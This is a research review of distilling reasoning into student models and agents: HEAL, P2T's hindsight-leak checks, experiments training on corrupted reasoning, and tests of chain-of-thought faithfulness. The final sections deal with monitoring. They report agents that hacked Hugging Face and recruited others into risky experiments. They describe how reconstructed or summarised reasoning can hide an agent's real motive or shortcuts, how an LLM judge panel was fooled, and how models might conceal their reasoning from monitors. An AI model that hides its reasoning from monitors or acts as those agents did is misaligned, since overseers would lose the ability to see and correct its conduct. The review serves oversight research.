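GPT-5.4 judged samples of 30 solutions from each stage. It counted a solution as faulty if the reasoning was invalid or used the answer as a shortcut.

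| Solutions | Faulty, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Forward, correct answer | 1 |
| Answer in prompt, before filter | 5 |
| Answer in prompt, after filter | 2 |
| Repaired, before filter | 8 |
| Repaired, after filter | 3 |
| Discarded by the filter | 17 |

The samples are small, but the filter doesn't discard solutions at random. It also discarded 13 acceptable solutions in the sample of 30. If one in ten of the remaining repaired solutions is faulty, the final training set contains about 250 faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but invalid reasoning can remain, and call the filter a heuristic that doesn't verify each step.

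HEAL still produced better students than rejection sampling. It raised a 14-billion-parameter student's average over five benchmarks from 40.6% to 58.9%, compared with 51.1% for rejection sampling with the same number of attempts. With two smaller students, HEAL beat rejection sampling by 6.1 and 2.8 points. Without the filter, the 14-billion-parameter student's average fell to 54.2%, and without the repaired solutions it fell to 54.4%. Cutting the failed attempts at a random point gave 56.1%, so where they are cut matters less than having repaired solutions.

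Differences in setup may explain why HEAL's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that rescued solutions do harm. Lee and colleagues' student learned from solutions it had written itself, and they tested it on problems it could mostly solve already. HEAL's students learned from a larger teacher and had much more room to improve. HEAL also trains in three stages, from forward solutions to repaired ones, and mixing everything together instead gave 54.7%. Rescued solutions can evidently be worth using despite their faults when the student has a lot to learn from them.

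### Building an agent's trajectory with the fix at hand

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) extends the idea to agents that repair software. Each task includes a real bug report, the code before the fix, the developers' eventual fix, and tests. Rejection sampling wastes many of these tasks, since one of the paper's teachers produced no passing fix for 70% of them.

The method, called P2T, uses the fix for clues about what an agent would have to find out. It builds new trajectories rather than explaining an existing log of actions, using several components with different access to the fix.

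| Component | Has access to | Does not have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | bug report, code, tests, fix | – |
| Blinded agent | bug report, code, its own history | fix, hidden tests, list of facts |
| Curator | bug report, history, facts now within reach | fix, tests, remaining facts |
| Judge | bug report, history, the curator's step | fix, tests, list of facts |

The proposer works backward from the fix and lists the facts and milestones that lead to it, along with an action that would reveal or produce each one. The critic removes any item that gives away the fix or that nobody would think to look for without already knowing the fix. The resulting graph shows which items depend on which, with a median of 18 items per task.

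The blinded agent then works on the bug, ten steps at a time, in two separate tries. In each try, the curator may replace one step with a step that heads for a fact within reach, and the blinded agent carries on from there. A verifier checks which facts the trajectory has established. The score for a step is

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{facts newly established}}{\text{facts within reach}}$$

and drops to zero if the step establishes anything whose prerequisites are still missing. Among the candidates that make enough progress, the system chooses the shortest, keeps its first five steps, and repeats the process. The finished trajectory enters the training data only if its fix passes the tests.

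Two checks guard against hindsight leaks in the curator's step. A simple program compares the file names, functions and other identifiers in the step with those in the history, and rejects the step if any are new. It rejected 13.4% of the curator's steps, although the curator's instructions already forbade new identifiers. The judge, a language model, then decides whether the history supports every claim in the step. After a rejection, the curator can't try again with the same fact at the same place, because it might find a wording that merely hides the leak.

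### One bug, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, a function in a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services ignores the filter a user gives it, so it returns the rules for all security groups instead of one. The fix changes a single line so that the function reads its filter with the same helper that neighboring functions in the file use.

The proposer's first list included the statement that "the fix is to call" that helper. The critic removed the statement because it leaked the answer, and asked for facts that would lead to the answer instead, such as how a neighboring function reads its filters.

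Without help, the blinded agent searched a different layer of the code, rewrote parts of it over about a hundred steps, and broke an existing test. In P2T's version, the curator replaced one empty thought with a suggestion to first check how the neighboring function parses its filters, since it is "the closest sibling and should reveal the standard pattern". The blinded agent then ran the search, noticed the helper, looked up what it does, and found the fix.

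A thought explaining why the faulty call fails would not have passed at that point, because nobody had yet opened the code that shows the cause. WebSailor's method lacks this kind of restriction.

The curator used the list to decide where to go, but it isn't allowed to mention the list, so the reason it gives in its thought is a post-hoc justification. The thought is still well supported, and a sensible programmer might well have written it. Most of the thoughts around it are the blinded agent's own.

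### Results, and what the checks contributed

A 32-billion-parameter student trained on P2T's trajectories fixed 50.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 39.6% when trained with ordinary rejection sampling. The P2T-trained student's runs also cost about 15% less. Rejection sampling reached only 43.2% when given four passes over the tasks and slightly more computing time than P2T used.

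Most of the gain came from tasks that the teacher couldn't solve alone. When *From Patches to Trajectories* limited P2T to as many trajectories as rejection sampling had produced, the student scored 42.4%, a gain of 2.8 points.

Removing the checks on the curator's step lowered the score from 50.4% to 43.2%. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 8.2 points and scored slightly below rejection sampling. This is the most direct evidence so far that hindsight leaks harm an agent, because the tasks, the teacher and the rest of the method stayed the same.

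The checks can't remove every trace of the fix. When the researchers showed the list of facts and milestones to a blinded agent from the start, its success rate rose from 29% to 94%, so the list contains most of what an agent needs to solve a task. The curator uses only a little of the list at a time and can't state what it hasn't seen, but it can still choose where to look. Its guesses will therefore be right too often, like the well-informed guess about tree rings in the WebSailor example.

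### Whether the checks would work for web research

The P2T paper suggests that the method could extend to other tasks with a checkable result, but doesn't test it on agents that browse the web. WebSailor's data would be a natural place to try, because WebSailor builds each question from a graph of linked facts and so already has something like P2T's list.

A check on names and numbers would also catch the most obvious leak in the tree-ring example, where a thought mentions the year 300 before any search has revealed it. The check would have to be looser than the one for code, because a programmer can find nearly every relevant name in the files, while a researcher often has to search for something that no page has mentioned yet. A strict check would reject a good thought such as "It could come from tree rings, ice cores or lake sediment." A developer could allow such guesses if a blinded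 agent also produces them from the same history. That would need several samples per step, but it would also help with the leak that is harder to catch, where the writer guesses tree rings because it has seen the result.

The web is also harder to restore to an earlier state than a code repository. P2T restores the files and tries again from the same point, so a web version would need stored copies of pages and search results. And a correct final answer is weaker evidence than passing tests, since an agent can guess a name without checking the clues.

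### Reasoning in the right style, from the wrong source

None of these methods recovers the reasoning that led a teacher to a particular action. A translated solution may say "maybe induction works here" and then abandon induction, but the translator already had the finished solution, so the passage doesn't record real uncertainty. It expresses doubt because forward solutions tend to contain some at that point. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is causally faithful.

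Real forward attempts don't solve this either. UI-TARS, for instance, samples reasons that lead its own early model to a click, but the person who made the recording may have had different ones. Even the original teacher could not reliably recover its own lost reasoning by trying again. Suppose it takes an action for one reason 60% of the time and for another reason 40% of the time. A fresh attempt that ends in the same action will then match the original reason only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a developer who has only the action can't tell which attempts match.

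## What students do with the reasoning they are trained on

Developers can't recover a teacher's real reasons, which matters mainly if the content of the training thoughts affects the student. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether it does by training students on deliberately damaged reasoning.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 correct solutions that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had written for competition mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on the intact solutions and then on damaged copies. The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

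| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Intact solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar words removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

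(The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The student learned almost as much from solutions with wrong answers as from correct ones. A single wrong step can ruin a long solution, so much of the reasoning in that data was probably sound. The result with random digits is more surprising, but the student could still learn from the surrounding words which method to try and when to check a result. When every digit was random, the student presumably learned to write random digits in its answers too.

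Breaking up the order of the steps did far more harm. The student learned phrases that go with careful reasoning but not how to use them. After training on shuffled steps, it began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other solutions, it sometimes included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted all the reasoning steps and left only the tidy write-up at the end of each solution, the student performed worse than before training. They conclude that students need examples of errors, dead ends and recoveries. This suggests a risk for pipelines like WebSailor's, which replace a teacher's deliberation with short justifications, although a WebSailor trajectory still includes failed searches among its actions.

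### Toy tasks where a program can check the reasoning

Nobody can check pages of natural language mechanically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct path and a log from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each entry in the log names a cell that the algorithm considers or finishes with, so a program can replay the log and find mistakes. In a second dataset, they kept each maze and its path but replaced the log with one from a different maze.

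On the kind of maze used in training, a model trained without logs found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct logs and 83.3% for one trained on swapped logs. The gap between the last two was much wider on cave-like mazes, where swapped logs led to 89.1% and correct logs to 56.2%. Yet when models trained on swapped logs found a correct path, the log they wrote before it was never valid.

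Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got a different result with synthetic word problems, although the two groups overlap. Their models were also very small and trained from scratch, on problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Reasoning in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
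|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here swapped reasoning was slightly worse than none, and correct reasoning was far better than either on long problems. These results may differ from those on the mazes because each step of a word problem uses numbers from earlier steps, so the model needs somewhere to store them.

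That would also fit the results for scrambled sentences. No reader could follow the scrambled part, but it still contained the right names and numbers. With 30% scrambled, the model did three times as well on 15-operation problems as a model without reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests viewing reasoning tokens this way, as storage that carries a computation from one step to the next. The information the tokens store for the model may differ from their meaning in English.

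Even models trained only on correct reasoning sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The share of right answers reached this way was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on those with 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had no formatting or arithmetic errors, so their faults could be found only by comparing them with the problem. For example, if a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, a model can use the number of manatees in place of the number of glands per manatee and still get the right total.

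### Right answers after wrong facts

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied pretrained models on reading comprehension. They used short reasoning traces, built from templates, that name the question type and the relevant fact. In the damaged version, the trace gets both wrong, but the answer after it is still correct.

The results vary by dataset. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.3% after training without reasoning, 52.9% with correct reasoning and 63.9% with wrong reasoning. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, it scored 3.4%, 26.3% and 20.3%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger student, scored 82.9% on the first dataset without reasoning, 82.0% with correct reasoning and 79.3% with wrong reasoning.

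A student trained on wrong reasoning can learn to give a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning it writes. In one sample, the question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. A small Llama model trained this way wrote that it needed the fact about his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. In its training data, the answer had never followed from the stated fact, so the model had not learned to use the fact to find the answer.

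Training on a strong teacher's accurate reasoning can also make a student's reasoning less reliable. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's original reasoning about medical exam questions. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% on single answers, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it took a majority vote over 64 attempts. But a model acting as judge found factual errors in 50.3% of the student's reasoning steps, compared with 30.6% before training and 17.3% for the teacher.

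The exact error rates depend on the judge, but the student's rate rises after training whichever judge is used. A clinical expert who labeled 150 steps without knowing their source found the same ordering, with errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before training, 40.7% after training, and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. Checking final answers would not have caught the problem, because the error rate also rose on questions the student got right both before and after training.

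Jiang and colleagues think this happens when a student can imitate the form of an expert's explanation but lacks the knowledge behind it. Hindsight leaks can have much the same effect. But the DeepSeek model wrote its reasoning without hindsight, so a teacher's original reasoning can also cause this when the teacher knows much more than the student.

### Two apprentices with identical records

None of these scores shows whether a student's reasoning produced its answer. Ye, Liu and colleagues argued in *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) that correct outputs can't show this either, because reasoning that led to an answer and reasoning written to fit it can leave exactly the same record.

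Suppose two apprentices work in many kitchens without salt. Whenever there is a bottle of soy sauce on the counter, both say "I'll use soy sauce" and take it. Whenever there isn't, both say "I'll look for more salt" and open the cupboard. The first apprentice acts on what they just said, while the second acts on what they see and would do the same without saying anything.

Rejection sampling would keep the records of both apprentices. To tell them apart, someone has to make each say "I'll look for more salt" with the soy sauce bottle in view. The first will then open the cupboard, while the second will take the bottle.

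Ye and colleagues propose a different test for choosing worked examples to put in a prompt. They turn each piece of reasoning into a small program, run it on similar problems with different numbers, and keep the reasoning if the results are usually right. With Llama-3-8B, this kept 52% of the mathematics examples, whereas checking only the answers kept 86%. Accuracy on a harder variant of grade-school problems rose from 63.7% to 66.0%. On questions about dates, it rose from 53.6% to 62.8%, but examples written by people reached 73.2%.

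This test can remove reasoning that only happens to fit one answer. But a model could still pass by picking an answer first and then writing out a general method for reaching it. The test is therefore better at finding well-supported reasoning than at identifying what caused the model's answer.

### Cutting the chain and planting hints

Most tests of faithfulness alter either the chain of thought or the prompt. Some cut the chain short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. Others add a hint to the prompt, then check whether its use is stated in the chain.

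Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, combined the two on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science. For the first test, they stopped the chain after each step and measured the model's confidence in the answer it would eventually give:

$$c_i = p(A \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r_1, \dots, r_i$ are the first $i$ steps of reasoning, and $A$ is the final answer. If $c_i$ is already high at $i = 0$ and stays flat, the model probably had its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

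One study compared three groups of models. The distilled models, which are the students here, had learned from DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning. They changed their first answer in 65% of cases, often from wrong to right, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned models' confidence mostly stayed flat, which suggests that their chains of thought mainly justified an answer they already had.

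The students also started out much less certain, so their first answers were often little more than guesses. Their confidence tended to jump near the end of the chain, often at the last step.

For the second test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random, or hid an answer in the question's metadata. They looked at the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In two of the smaller distilled students, confidence in that answer often rose during the chain, even when the chain contained no mention of using the hint. If these students had simply taken the answer from the hint, their confidence should have been high from the start.

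Stopping such a chain halfway may well change the model's answer, so the text helped to produce it. But the chain misdescribes how the model reached the answer, because it leaves out the professor. Some of the models trained with reinforcement learning showed the opposite pattern. They wrote that they had used the hint, but their confidence was already high before they wrote any reasoning, so the chain had little influence.

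These tests have limits. A flat line doesn't prove that reasoning is unfaithful, since a model can accurately describe how it reached an answer it already has. The hint test detects only one kind of omission.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model began its chain of thought. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in other directions, so the early signal helped determine the answer.

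### Tests on agents

All of those models answered questions. There is much less evidence on agents, and some of it is weak.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent write its reasoning, inverted the first step, and let the agent continue. Its final answer hardly changed in 77% of cases. The paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited chains in another, and its rates for individual subjects don't fit the overall figure well. The test also penalizes an agent for noticing and correcting a false premise, even though doing so is good reasoning. In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans don't cause global warming, and it still ended with the accepted view.

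Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving model that writes an explanation before it plots a path. On 200 scenes, they compared the model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded good driving. After training, its path was often closer to an expert driver's even when its explanation was no better or had become worse. In this comparison, they didn't change the explanations to see what happened to the path, so the results show only that driving and explaining can improve separately.

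They also propose editing the scene as a more direct test. If the model writes that it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, they remove the tree from the image and check whether the model stays in its lane. A version they trained to keep its explanations consistent with the scene and the path responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. This test can expose a false reason, but it can't show that the written explanation influenced the driving, because a model might react to the tree directly and mention it only for the reader.

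In the OpenCUA results described earlier, the student did almost as well when it named its next click without writing a thought first. This suggests that agents often don't need their thoughts for simple steps.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

The most useful experiment would be to train two copies of a student on the same actions, one with the teacher's original thoughts and one with reconstructed thoughts, and then run the tests above on both. Apparently nobody has published this experiment. WebSailor's developers had both sets of thoughts for the same trajectories, so they would have needed little extra data to run it.

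The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained the matched students from the previous section on forward or backward solutions. In the training data, 26.6% of forward solutions and 47.4% of backward solutions stated the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning.

The habit of stating the answer early carried over to new problems, where the student had no answer to look at. The student trained on backward solutions did this 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student and 38.7% for the model before training. The gap was almost as large on problems that all three solved. Most of the loss in accuracy was also associated with early answers. A student trained only on the backward solutions that gave the answer early scored 64.2% on MATH500, compared with 86.2% for one trained on the other backward solutions.

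A student that states an answer early and then argues for it may have learned to justify its answers, or it may be guessing early and then checking the guess honestly. We can't tell which from the position of the answer alone. Cutting or altering these students' reasoning chains would help to settle it.

Bhambri and colleagues trained students on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, on summaries of it, or on post-hoc explanations of it by GPT-4o-mini. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for all but one student. The researchers also asked separate groups of 25 people to rate samples of each kind on a five-point scale for whether the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. R1's reasoning scored 3.3 and the post-hoc explanations scored 4.3. The raters could judge only how the text read, so a convincing false account could have scored just as well.

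Other researchers have compared students trained on real reasoning with students trained on reconstructed reasoning, but only by accuracy. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) makes this comparison for the open model MiMo, and warns that higher accuracy doesn't show that the reconstruction recovered the original reasoning. *RECAST* (2026) likewise treats a reconstructed chain as a stand-in whose faithfulness needs separate evaluation.

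### What a monitor would miss

In August 2026, the evaluator METR read the original chains of thought of the OpenAI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face. Puduppully and colleagues recount that these revealed agents recruiting others into risky experiments, and one that considered sacrificing its own success for the group.

If a developer had only the logged actions of such an agent and asked another model to justify each one concisely, that model might explain a message to another agent as "I'll share this result so that we don't repeat each other's work." The agent could have had a worse motive that the log didn't show. A student trained on that data would learn the action together with an innocent reason. Developers would try to filter out trajectories from an obvious attack, but an agent that quietly takes a shortcut would be much harder to spot.

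Doubts are likely to disappear in the same way, because a writer who knows that a search succeeded has little reason to record that the agent nearly tried something else. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that the summaries companies publish in place of raw reasoning may remove the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They haven't tested this, but the argument applies at least as well to reconstructed thoughts, which, unlike summaries, are written without access to the original reasoning.

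A monitor also can't assume that a model with tidy reasoning planned clearly. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions with no unnecessary steps, 99.9% of the models' solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps either. The figure was only 40.2% for models trained on solutions that worked out every quantity in the problem. But when the researchers changed only the question at the end of some problems, the model trained on solutions without unnecessary steps sometimes still computed quantities that only the original question needed. It had partly learned what a solution usually looks like, which, in its training problems, was hard to distinguish from working out what the question required.

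The model that reads a chain of reasoning can also misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a panel of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code, and gave the panel the code and the correct answer. For each of the three models whose analyses it graded, the panel was less accurate than always guessing the most common label. It marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the panel unanimously accepted a technical-sounding explanation of how a program could write past the end of its memory, although two human reviewers recognized that the mechanism was impossible.

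The other case study by Li, Ma and colleagues has the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so did a rule based only on the answer, not the reasoning. They conclude that developers need separate evidence on whether a reasoning chain is faithful and whether a monitor can use it to catch bad behavior.

Some developers now try to train models to be easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) presents training methods meant to make a model's chain of thought contain evidence when a change to the input has influenced the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds that the training shouldn't teach a model to write chains that look easy to monitor while it can still conceal its reasoning, though according to the paper no training objective can guarantee this. Training on reconstructed thoughts could accidentally have a similar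 effect, because the thoughts are easy to read and nobody has checked whether they mention what actually drove the action.

### When a student needs its thoughts

More hopefully, a student that has to act through its written thoughts may come to depend on them, whoever wrote the examples it learned from. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Li, Ma and colleagues, distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes from one that carries out the computation. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the steps have to appear in the text in some form, and a monitor has a chance of seeing them.

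Students of R1 changed their answers partway through their reasoning much more often than other models did. On long word problems, models trained on correct reasoning did far better than models trained without any. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after training on a teacher's reasoning, a student attended more to the sentences its teacher attended to, though shared attention doesn't prove that the two models reason alike.

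But all these students learned from reasoning that a teacher or a program had produced on the way to the answer. Training on reconstructed thoughts might make a student depend on its thoughts in a less useful way. Such thoughts tend to state the action, and the student can learn to copy it from the thought. Changing the thought will then change the action, so the student will pass that test of faithfulness without using any of the reasons.

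A tester could check this by changing the reasons and the announcement separately. In the WebSailor example, the agent searches for a chronology that ends in about 450. The history doesn't show whether the chronology comes from tree rings or ice cores, so the agent has no grounds to correct either guess. Suppose the student has written that tree rings are the most likely source and that it will therefore search for a tree-ring series. The tester changes "tree rings" to "ice cores" in the reason, deletes the announcement, and lets the student continue. If the student now searches for ice cores, the reason had some influence on the search. If it still searches for tree rings, the choice came from somewhere else, and someone monitoring the agent would learn from the thought what it was about to do but not why.
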